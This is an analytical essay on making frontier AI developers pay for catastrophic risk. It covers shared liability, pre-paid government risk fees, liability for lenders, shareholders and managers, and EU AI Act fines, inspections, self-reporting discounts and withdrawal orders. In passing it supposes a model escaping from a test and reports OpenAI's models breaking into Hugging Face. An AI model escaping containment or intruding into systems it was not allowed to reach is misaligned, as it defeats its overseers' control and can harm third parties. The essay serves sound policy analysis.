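Suppose there are five developers like the hypothetical one. If one of them causes the $1 trillion catastrophe, it pays its $50 billion, and the other four owe the remaining $950 billion but own only $200 billion between them. Victims receive 25 cents per dollar of loss instead of 5, and all five companies go bankrupt. The five richest real developers were worth roughly $8 trillion on the valuations available in late 2026, or half of what the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States, though their share prices would probably all fall together after a catastrophe.

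The scheme doesn't increase what a developer gains from its own precaution. The developer loses $50 billion if it causes the catastrophe, whether or not rivals pay the rest, so halving the risk is still worth only $250 million a year to it. But each of the four rivals would also lose $50 billion, so the precaution is now worth $250 million a year to each of them. If every rival contributed $70 million towards it, the developer would pay only $220 million, and all five companies would be better off.

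Friedman expects this shared interest to produce agreements on testing and outside audits, and more research into controlling AI. Developers now have little reason to pay for such research, because competitors can copy it once it is public. Under shared liability, a developer would want its competitors to copy it. Shared liability could also ease the race to market, since no company could safely profit from a rival's recklessness.

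Each developer would still prefer the others to do the inspecting. Suppose that inspecting one company closely enough to make it take the precaution would cost $0.3 billion a year. Its four rivals would gain $1 billion in total but only $0.25 billion each, so none of them would pay for the whole inspection. The developers would need a joint body, such as a mutual insurer, to share the cost.

Friedman would divide the unpaid damages according to each company's riskiness, so a safer company would owe less. But the suggested measures, such as computing power and revenue, mostly reflect a developer's size. Thorough testing does not lower either of these, so careful and careless developers of the same size would owe the same amount unless the formula also included inspection results.

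#### When the others should start paying

Sharing losses normally creates moral hazard. The simplest way to prevent it is to make the others pay only after the company responsible has lost everything, which Friedman calls an exhaustion threshold. The hypothetical developer would then have as much to lose as before.

But Friedman does not think bankruptcy is always desirable. The failing company might be close to an important safety discovery, or a less scrupulous buyer might acquire its staff and models. A lower threshold, such as a fixed sum, could keep it in business. If rivals began paying after the first $20 billion of damages, the hypothetical developer would have only $20 billion at stake, and its precaution would be worth $0.1 billion to it instead of $0.25 billion. Friedman proposes treating the rivals' payments as loans. If the developer repaid them all, it would lose as much as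 before, but a company that had just caused a catastrophe might never be able to repay them.

Friedman also argues that any remaining moral hazard would fall on the industry rather than the public, which would give rivals a stronger reason to watch one another. This is true only of losses the industry can pay. In the five-company example, the public would still bear $750 billion.

#### Cooperation or collusion

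Competing companies that supervise one another can easily break competition law. In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration*, Felstead (2025) examines the risk that American courts would treat safety agreements as a way to limit output, divide up the market or exchange sensitive information.

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett propose that developers test new models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would stop work on it and tell the others, who would stop work on similar models until someone had dealt with the danger. According to Lawfare, a court that considered such a pause a restriction on output would rule it illegal whatever its purpose, although the legal risk depends on how firmly the companies commit themselves. Friedman thinks genuine safety agreements would probably survive a legal challenge, but suggests writing an exemption into the law to be sure.

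An exemption would need limits, because developers that share liability also share some interests that conflict with the public's. Like the members of a mutual, they could agree on rules that burden small rivals. A developer that discovered a competitor's dangerous mistake might help fix it quietly without telling the regulator or the victims, since a successful lawsuit could cost all the developers money.

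Friedman acknowledges that the scheme would also do little if victims rarely won their cases against the company responsible. It could not easily include a foreign developer with no property in the country. And if a catastrophe destroyed the courts, nobody could collect from the company at fault or from its rivals. Shared liability would help against such a catastrophe only if the agreements developers made out of fear of smaller disasters happened to prevent it too.

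### Paying the state in advance

A government could charge developers for the whole risk before anything goes wrong. Under Trout's 2024 proposal, the AI Disaster Insurance Program, every developer that trains a model using more than a set amount of computing power would pay a fee for each training run. The government would promise to cover the damages if a disaster followed.

If the hypothetical developer paid an annual fee equal to its expected harm, the fee would be $10 billion without the precaution and $5 billion with it, so spending $0.5 billion would save it $5 billion. The fee would also discourage projects that do more harm than good. Even with the precaution, the developer would pay a total of $5.5 billion a year, which is the project's full cost to society, so it would continue only if the project were worth at least that much to it. Ordinary liability would cost the developer only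 $0.5 billion a year.

#### How the government would set the fee

Neither the state nor the developer can look up the probability of an AI catastrophe. Trout would have a government agency estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and ask a large group of experts how likely each disaster is. The group would include the developers, because they know things about their models that outsiders do not.

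Nobody can check these answers against outcomes, since most possible disasters never happen. Trout would use the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. The method rewards answers that turn out to be more common than the group predicted.

Suppose 100 experts each say whether the chance of disaster is 1% or 0.1%. On average they predict that 25 will say 1%, but 40 do. In Prelec's version, an answer's score is the natural logarithm of the ratio of its actual share to its predicted share. Those who said 1% score ln(40/25), or about 0.47, and those who said 0.1% score ln(60/75), or about −0.22. People generally have reason to think their own opinion is more common than others realise, so each expert can expect the highest score by answering honestly, but only if they expect most of the others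 to do the same.

A developer would lose far more from a higher fee than it could gain from an ordinary survey payment. Trout suggests making the payments much larger, or ignoring a developer's answers when calculating its own fee. The second option would tempt the developer to hurt a competitor by exaggerating the danger that competitor poses. In the running example, raising the estimate for a rival by only a hundredth of a percentage point would cost it $100 million a year. Independent experts would therefore have to make up most of the group. Trout would also fine developers that coordinated their answers and reward employees who exposed them.

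Honest experts can still be wrong. The table shows how errors would affect the hypothetical developer's choice.

| Experts' estimate of the yearly risk, without and with the precaution | Fee without the precaution | Fee with the precaution | Buys it for $0.5 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% and 0.5% (correct) | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 1% and 0.95% | $10 billion | $9.5 billion | Indifferent |
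| 0.1% and 0.05% | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | Indifferent |
| 1% and 1% | $10 billion | $10 billion | No |
| 10% and 5% | $100 billion | $50 billion | Yes, but cannot afford to continue |

The fee would work even if the experts underestimated the risk by a factor of almost ten, or noticed only a little over a tenth of the precaution's benefit. It would fail if they ignored the precaution entirely, which is a weakness of the proposal. Trout recommends basing the fee on computing power, and suggests asking experts, for example, how likely a disaster is for a model trained with a given amount of it. Their answer would be the same for a careful developer and a careless one. Trout criticises the old nuclear indemnity fees for the same flaw, since they depended on a reactor's maximum power and so gave operators no reason to run it more safely. The survey would have to ask about each developer's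 actual precautions.

Weil has a similar objection to taxing AI risk. A carbon tax works because every tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage, but two AI systems of the same size may pose very different dangers. Weil would wait for an accident to reveal the difference. Trout replies that waiting leads to unpredictable lawsuits, while with a yearly fee, developers know in advance what they can save by reducing the risk.

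#### Spending the money on safety research

Trout would use some of the fees to pay for safety research that all developers need but none wants to fund alone. Developers would choose which projects to support, and the government would add money through quadratic financing. Under this method, a project's total funding is the square of the sum of the square roots of its contributions.

If five developers each gave a project $10 million, the government would add $200 million, for a total of $250 million. If one developer gave the whole $50 million, the government would add nothing. The method favours research that several companies find useful over research that helps only one. A developer could cheat by secretly dividing its $50 million among five apparently separate donors to obtain the same $200 million, so Trout would require checks on who was giving.

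Five developers like the hypothetical one would pay $25 billion a year in fees after taking the precaution. But the state would pay an average of $25 billion a year for catastrophes, mostly because of a 2.5% yearly chance of a $1 trillion bill. Spending on research would leave its reserve short unless the research reduced expected losses by at least as much. Even if the state saved all the fees, it would need about 40 years to accumulate $1 trillion. Taxpayers would therefore pay for an early disaster, as they probably would without the scheme.

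As Trout recognises, the government's promise to pay would be worthless after a catastrophe that destroyed the state. The fee would still have influenced the developer beforehand, an advantage over damages and shared liability. But a one-in-a-million yearly chance of extinction would add $80 billion to the fee, more than the hypothetical developer owns. Many experts think the danger from AI as a whole is much greater than one in a million, and a government that based the fee on their estimates would in effect ban frontier development. To let development continue, it would have to count extinction at far less than the value of the lives lost, and the fee would then no longer cover the largest risk.

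### Lenders and suppliers

Lenders can demand safety measures as a condition of a loan. Suppose the hypothetical developer borrowed $50 billion and the law made its lenders liable for $200 billion of any damages it could not pay. At a 1% chance of catastrophe, the lenders would expect to lose $2 billion a year and would charge about four percentage points more interest. If they could verify that the developer had taken the precaution, they would halve the extra charge. The $1 billion saving, plus the $0.25 billion the precaution is already worth to the developer, would easily cover the precaution's cost.

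If lenders could not tell whether the developer had taken the precaution, they would charge the extra $2 billion a year either way. After five years, the developer would have $40 billion to lose instead of $50 billion, so it would value the precaution at $0.2 billion a year instead of $0.25 billion. Pitchford (1995) showed in *How Liable Should a Lender Be?* that making lenders fully liable for a polluting company's damage can make accidents more likely for this reason, and that partial liability can be better. The taxi owner in Che and Spier's example similarly stopped taking care when a higher interest rate left the owner with less to lose.

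Lender liability has the strengths and weaknesses of compulsory insurance, except that a company can avoid it by not borrowing. Frontier developers raise much of their money by selling shares. Their largest creditors in a bankruptcy might be their suppliers of computing power, which can see how much computing power a developer uses but not necessarily how carefully it tests. Making these suppliers liable would make some very rich companies answerable for losses, several of which also invest in the developers or compete with them.

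Contracts can also move liability from frontier developers to smaller firms with less money. The Future of Life Institute (2026), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, says developers use contracts this way, and its model bill would hold developers strictly liable. Letting developers pass on responsibility for a catastrophe would reduce deterrence as well as compensation, because a small firm that builds an app on someone else's model has little to lose and cannot retrain the model.

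### Shareholders

Legislators could remove shareholders' limited liability for catastrophes and make each of them pay a share of the unpaid damages. If all the shareholders could pay, they would together bear the full $1 trillion, and the precaution would be worth $5 billion a year to them. A 1% owner of the hypothetical developer would owe up to $9.5 billion. Few investors would accept that, and the shares would tend to pass to people with little money or to owners the courts could not reach.

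A limited version is more practical. Until the 1930s, shareholders of a failed American national bank could owe up to the face value of their shares on top of what they had invested. If the hypothetical developer's shareholders together owed up to $50 billion more after a catastrophe, they would have $100 billion at stake, just enough to make the precaution break even. Unlike a bond, this would not lock up any money, but the state would have to collect from shareholders after the disaster, when many of their other investments might also have collapsed.

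American pollution rose after the *Bestfoods* ruling, which suggests that owners respond to liability rules. But those owners were parent companies that controlled the polluters, whereas small shareholders can do little about safety other than sell their shares.

The law could target investors that influence a developer's decisions. Ramakrishnan describes a lawsuit alleging that Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, knew OpenAI had cut short its testing of the model GPT-4o but still approved the release through a joint safety board. If courts made investors liable for taking part in such decisions, some would supervise more carefully, but others would protect themselves by giving up their seats on safety boards and asking fewer questions. Liability based on the size of an investor's shareholding would not create this incentive to stay uninformed.

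### Managers

Several lawsuits over suicides allege that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, moved up the launch of GPT-4o to beat Google by a day and overruled safety staff who wanted more time. The company has responded in court that it tested the model thoroughly and took reasonable precautions. Whatever the courts decide, the cases show that lawyers can trace a safety decision to a particular person.

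No manager could pay for a catastrophe, but to deter a breach, a penalty only has to outweigh what the manager gains from it. Suppose an executive would earn a $5 million bonus for launching on time. With a 25% chance of detection, a personal penalty above $20 million would outweigh the bonus, while it would take a fine of more than $6 billion to outweigh the value of the company's lead. A founder is harder to deter. If an early launch raised the value of a $20 billion shareholding by 1%, the founder would gain $200 million, and the penalty would have to exceed $800 million.

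These penalties would achieve little if the company or its insurer paid them, so legislators would have to forbid that. Legislators could also ban a manager from running an AI company, or impose a prison sentence for deliberately deceiving a regulator, neither of which depends on the manager's wealth. Both would be harsh punishments for an honest mistake in a field where nobody knows how to make the most capable systems safe, and they might drive cautious people out of the job. The penalties would also give managers more reason to hide problems. Personal penalties would suit a clear duty, such as reporting test results truthfully, better than a general duty to prevent catastrophes.

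According to Ramakrishnan, the liability rule can also affect who has influence inside a company. Under a negligence rule, a developer's chief lawyer can tell its leaders that good testing might save the company from ruin. Under strict liability, the lawyer can no longer make that argument once the harm exceeds the company's assets, and the engineers and salespeople may have more say.

The prospect of dying in an extinction gives managers much less reason for caution than the danger warrants. Weil's example is a project with a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world and a 50% chance of earning $100 billion. The expected loss to the world would be $80 billion, and the company's expected gain would be $50 billion. A manager who valued their own life at $10 million would value the risk of dying at only $10. A court could not punish that manager after an extinction, but it could impose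 a personal penalty beforehand for skipping a required test.

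## How should fines be combined with the other instruments?

A fine at the EU's 3% ceiling and ordinary liability can together make the hypothetical developer buy its $0.5 billion precaution, though neither would do so alone. The combination works only if the authority collects the fine within about two years of the breach, or within about seven years if the developer must also hold $20 billion of insurance.

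### Why use rules and liability together?

A regulator that cannot tell how dangerous each company is has to set one safety rule for all of them. Companies know more about their own dangers, so liability lets each one match its care to its risk, but a company will take too little care if it might escape a lawsuit or be unable to pay. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1983) combines the two by requiring each company to meet the rule to operate and also holding it liable for any harm it causes. The most dangerous companies then do more than the rule requires, so the regulator can set a looser rule than it would without liability and spare safer companies needless expense.

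In Shavell's numerical example, a company could do between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Without liability, the best rule requires every company to spend $86.12 on care. If each company has $80,000 in assets and a 90% chance of being sued after an accident, the best rule requires only $70, and the rule raises spending only at companies that could do less than about $13,000 of harm. If each has $60,000 and a 50% chance of being sued, the best rule is again $86.12, and liability adds nothing because no company spends more than the rule requires.

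The hypothetical developer is a more extreme case, because its assets would cover only 5% of the catastrophe. Shavell's result therefore seems to favour a safety rule alone. But in the model a company must meet the rule to operate, whereas a developer in Europe can break it and risk a fine. Shavell treats imperfect enforcement as a minor complication, but it matters a great deal when a ceiling keeps the fine too low to make the developer comply. Liability can then help enforce the rule, even if it would never make the developer do more than the rule requires.

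*Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation* (Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen, 1987) gives a reason to combine liability with safety regulation even when bankruptcy is not a concern. Under a negligence rule, a company cannot be sure how much care a court will demand. Extra care makes an accident less likely and a court less likely to find the company negligent. If the company can predict the court's standard fairly well, the lower chance of being found negligent may lead it to take too much care. If the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes the company's chance of losing in court, so it takes too little. A minimum safety rule always increases care, so it helps when companies would otherwise take too little and adds waste when they would take too much.

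Their example of a technology with an uncertain standard was genetic engineering, and frontier AI is in a similar position now. A safety rule could therefore be useful even for a developer rich enough to pay for the damage from a catastrophe.

Schmitz (2000), in *On the Joint Use of Liability and Safety Regulation*, objects that in the model of Kolstad and colleagues, a well-enforced rule would produce the right amount of care by itself, so they have not explained why liability is also needed. Schmitz also shows that Shavell's case for using both fails if all companies are equally rich and courts raise damages to make up for missed lawsuits. But using both does help when companies differ in wealth, because the rule controls those with little to lose and liability controls the rest.

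That description fits AI developers, which range from start-ups worth a few billion dollars to groups worth trillions. A regulator could in theory apply the rule only to the poorer ones, though Schmitz notes that this might violate the right to equal treatment. Doing so would also be unwise, because a rich developer may skip tests to stay ahead of its rivals, and none of these models includes that motive.

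### Adding up the incentives

If the chance of detection is 25%, the precaution saves the company $0.30 billion in expected fines and $0.25 billion in expected damages. The total, $0.55 billion, is more than the precaution costs. Adding liability to the fine lowers the chance of detection at which the precaution breaks even from 42% to 21%.

An eight-year delay, discounted at 10% a year, reduces the present value of the expected fine to $0.14 billion, and the combination then fails. The table shows the precaution's total value to the developer, including the effect of $20 billion of compulsory insurance.

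| Instruments | Fine paid at once | Fine paid after eight years |
|---|---|---|
| Fine alone | $0.30 billion (does not buy) | $0.14 billion (does not buy) |
| Fine and liability | $0.55 billion (buys) | $0.39 billion (does not buy) |
| Fine, liability and insurance priced at the expected loss | $0.65 billion (buys) | $0.49 billion (does not buy) |
| Fine, liability and insurance priced at three times the expected loss | $0.85 billion (buys) | $0.69 billion (buys) |

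A $20 billion bond funded with new money from shareholders would have the same effect as insurance priced at the expected loss. The expensive insurance in the last row would be enough even without a fine.

These calculations rest on several simplifications, and the margin is thin. The combination works only if the Commission imposes at least five-sixths of the maximum fine, whereas Ireland's record fine on Meta was 28% of the maximum. It also fails if victims of a catastrophe would have less than an 80% chance of winning damages. If the breach also gave the developer a lead over competitors worth $1 billion, its gain would rise to $1.5 billion, far more than any total in the table. But a developer with a market value of $200 billion would buy the precaution even without the threat of a fine, provided its managers acted in shareholders' interests and accepted the estimated odds of a catastrophe.

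Legislators could strengthen the combination by exempting developers that followed the rules from liability. The precaution would then save the developer all of its $0.5 billion in expected damages instead of half. Even if the fine came eight years late, the total saving would be $0.64 billion. But the developer would have no reason to do more than the rules required, and anyone harmed despite its compliance would receive nothing from it. Shavell notes that under the general legal principle, a company can obey every regulation and still be liable. It seems wise to keep that principle while nobody can specify what makes a frontier model safe.

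### Collecting the fine sooner

Requiring a developer to deposit the fine when the authority imposes it would prevent the developer from gaining by dragging out an appeal. The developer would get the money back with interest if it won the appeal. Companies that appeal against the European Commission's competition fines already have to pay provisionally or provide a bank guarantee. But Ireland's Data Protection Commission cannot collect a fine while an appeal is pending.

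If an investigation took six years and the appeal another two, a deposit would bring payment forward by two years. This would raise the expected fine's value at the time of the breach from $0.14 billion to $0.17 billion. With liability and insurance priced at the expected loss, the total would be $0.52 billion, just enough to make the developer buy the precaution. Without insurance, the total would be $0.42 billion, so the authority would also have to investigate faster.

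One objection is that a deposit punishes a company before a court has confirmed that it did anything wrong. The burden would be small for the hypothetical developer. If locked-up money costs 3% a year more than it earns, a $1.2 billion deposit would cost $36 million a year. But a start-up facing a €15 million fine might be unable to pay the deposit and so unable to appeal. A court could let such a company provide a guarantee or pay in instalments, though a company that cannot get a bank guarantee is also the least likely to pay later.

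Charging interest on the fine could remove the gain from delay without requiring a deposit. To cancel the gain from all eight years, interest would have to run from the date of the breach at the developer's own discount rate, which would raise a $1.2 billion fine to about $2.6 billion. That is more than 6% of the developer's present revenue, so the law would have to exempt interest from the 3% ceiling. The company would also have to pay interest for delays caused by the authority. Charging interest only from the date of the decision would be fairer, but the company would still gain from a long investigation.

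The rules on AI fines allow for long investigations and give the European Commission little reason to finish quickly. Under its implementing regulation, the Commission has five years from the end of a breach to impose a fine. A request for information or another investigative step restarts that period, up to a total of ten years, not counting time spent in the Court of Justice.

### Inspections and daily penalties

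Inspections can raise the chance of detecting a violation while the developer can still pay a fine. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, the AI Office can evaluate a model to check compliance if the developer's documents are not enough. It can also investigate systemic risks, particularly after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The European Commission may demand as much access as the developer gives its own employees, including the ability to change the model's internal state while testing it.

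These investigations examine particular concerns, so a developer that writes convincing documents may never face one. Routine inspections would be better suited to a breach that leaves no victim. With liability in place and a fine that comes eight years late, the chance of detection would have to reach 45% to make the breach unprofitable.

Inspecting a developer is expensive, but it costs little compared with the harm the developer could cause. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff in July 2026. According to Lawfare, the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. If each of them cost $500,000 a year, including computing power, the total would be $80 million a year, compared with the $4.5 billion annual net gain to society from the precaution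 alone.

Security is a more serious objection than cost. Every outside inspector with access to a model's weights is another person who might leak them or whose computer a spy might break into. The Commission's rules require outside experts to maintain security protocols. Inspectors could reduce the danger further by working on the developer's premises, although the developer might then more easily watch what they tested.

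A penalty that grows daily is meant to stop a developer from continuing a breach after the authority has found it. Skipping the precaution saves the hypothetical developer about $1.4 million a day. In September 2026, US senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced a bill with penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026). Even at the maximum, those penalties would exceed the developer's saving only if it committed at least six violations at once. The EU's limit on daily penalties for AI systems, about $5.5 million for this developer, is about four times the saving.

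It is doubtful whether the Commission can impose daily penalties over general-purpose models. Its implementing regulation sets time limits for such penalties, but Article 101 lists only fines. Legislators could settle the question by extending the 5% rate to models.

Daily penalties that start with an order do little to deter a breach the developer expects to hide. If they ran from the first day of the breach, a year at the 5% rate would cost $2 billion, just enough to remove the developer's gain at a 25% chance of detection, even without liability. But a long breach could then produce a ruinous bill, particularly if the developer had misunderstood a vague rule. Some faults may also take months of research to fix. The authority could pause the daily penalty while the model was switched off, so that the developer would pay only for the time it ran a dangerous model.

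### Who is paid first in a bankruptcy

After a catastrophe, an unpaid fine could compete with victims' claims for whatever the developer still owned. A $1.2 billion fine would make almost no difference to victims with $1 trillion of claims, but a fine matters more in a smaller disaster. Suppose a developer with $5 billion owed its victims $6 billion and the state a $2 billion fine. The victims would receive $3.75 billion if the court treated both debts alike, and the full $5 billion if the fine ranked behind their claims.

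The developer's owners lose everything whether the victims or the fine are paid first, so paying victims first doesn't weaken deterrence. In an American liquidation, fines already generally rank behind ordinary creditors. Punitive damages do too, which would weaken Weil's proposal if a developer went bankrupt after a small accident, because lenders would be paid before the victims received their punitive award.

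The objection to ranking fines last is that lenders could then ignore them. If a fine might be paid ahead of their loans, lenders would want proof that the developer was following the rules. As with lender liability, this pressure helps only if lenders can check the developer's conduct. Ranking fines behind victims' claims is therefore easy to defend, but ranking them ahead of loans is risky.

A deposit raises the same issue. If a developer caused a disaster while its appeal was pending, the state would be holding $1.2 billion that the victims could otherwise claim. The law could make that money available to victims first. It could do the same with fines already collected by paying them into a compensation fund.

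### Rewarding developers that report

Heavier fines make it more tempting to hide an incident. Suppose a developer skips a precaution and later discovers that its model escaped from a test as a result. With a 25% chance of detection and no discount for reporting, keeping quiet would save the developer an expected $0.9 billion. Raising the maximum fine to 10% of revenue would increase the expected saving to $3 billion.

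With a 25% chance of detection, an extra penalty for concealment would change this only if it were more than three times the original fine, or over $3.6 billion here. A discount for reporting is more practical, but it must exceed 75% to make reporting cheaper than silence. Slow enforcement weakens the fine and also the incentive to report, because a developer that reports pays now. If a concealed breach would lead to a fine only after eight years, the discount must be about 88%.

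Leniency for cartels relies on accomplices who might confess first, so aviation is a closer comparison for AI. The US aviation regulator generally waives penalties for pilots who promptly report an unintentional violation to a confidential programme run by NASA. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. The programme has received more than a million reports, which shows that people will describe their own mistakes when it is safe, but the total does not measure how many crashes the reports have prevented. Frontier AI developers are so few that they could hardly report anonymously, and their reports could also help victims sue.

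A similar rule for AI could waive fines for near misses that a developer reported within days, reduce them for careless breaches and give no discount for deliberate ones. A developer might then break rules freely, knowing it could confess if anything went wrong. Making the discount just large enough that confessing is cheaper would avoid most of this problem, because the developer would still pay about what it had expected to pay by staying silent. The authority could also withdraw the discount for repeat offenders.

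The AI Act gives developers little assurance that reporting themselves would lower their fines. Article 101, unlike the article on AI systems, does not list self-reporting among the factors the European Commission must consider when setting a fine. The Commission could publish a fixed scale of discounts for self-reporting without new legislation.

It also needs sources other than the developer. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of it from a company blog post. The Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes a confidential channel the Commission has opened for whistleblowers, along with complaint forms for the public and for companies that build on others' models. Staying silent is riskier for a developer when its employees might report a breach, so a smaller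 discount is enough to get it to come forward.

### Orders to restrict, withdraw or pause a model

Some breaches, such as one that brings a lead worth $50 billion, are too profitable for any fine to deter. A developer close to bankruptcy may ignore even a small fine. An order to switch off the model does not have to outweigh the developer's gain, provided the authority can enforce it. The authority can also use such an order when the danger is weeks away and a fine would come too late.

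Under *Article 93*, the European Commission can request that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is "necessary and appropriate". It can also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only after an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Cornelißen reports that in September 2026 the Commission's spokesman said it would use recalls and similar powers "in extreme cases and where necessary".

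The implementing regulation also lets the European Commission act faster when there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health or safety. The Commission can then keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. It needs only a prima facie finding that the developer has broken the law, meaning that the evidence appears sufficient at first sight.

The stated penalty for ignoring a request under Article 93 is only another fine under the 3% ceiling. If a quarter of the hypothetical developer's revenue came from Europe, it would lose more revenue than the maximum fine after about six weeks off the European market. A developer that cared only about money might therefore refuse a longer withdrawal, unless the Commission could fine it repeatedly or a court could order its service blocked. Daily penalties would be most valuable here, because the total would keep rising for as long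 as the developer refused.

These orders also have limited reach. Withdrawing a model from Europe would not stop someone elsewhere from using it to design a virus that then spread to Europe. It also might not stop the developer from running the model internally. If the developer had published the weights, no order could retrieve the copies people had already downloaded.

An unnecessary order can also do great damage. Suppose several governments made the hypothetical developer switch off all its models for three months, costing it $10 billion in revenue. If society's loss were about the same, the pause would be worthwhile only if it removed at least a 1% chance of the $1 trillion catastrophe. The normal risk over three months is 0.25%. The governments would therefore need either evidence that the danger was unusually high or a narrower order, such as one disabling a single dangerous capability.

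Gathering that evidence requires people who can test a frontier model in days and explain the results to a judge. Otherwise, the judge might suspend the order, as an Irish court did with an order against TikTok. The authority would also need to decide in advance what the developer must show before the model can return. Without that standard, a temporary pause could last indefinitely or end under political pressure.

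The European Commission can avoid a court fight by negotiating. If a developer offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and declare that it has no further grounds for action. It can reopen the case if the developer breaks them. This could get the precaution in place within weeks, but a developer that expected such a deal would have no reason to take it until it was caught. The Commission could accept the commitments and still fine the developer for the period before it made them, with a discount for settling quickly.
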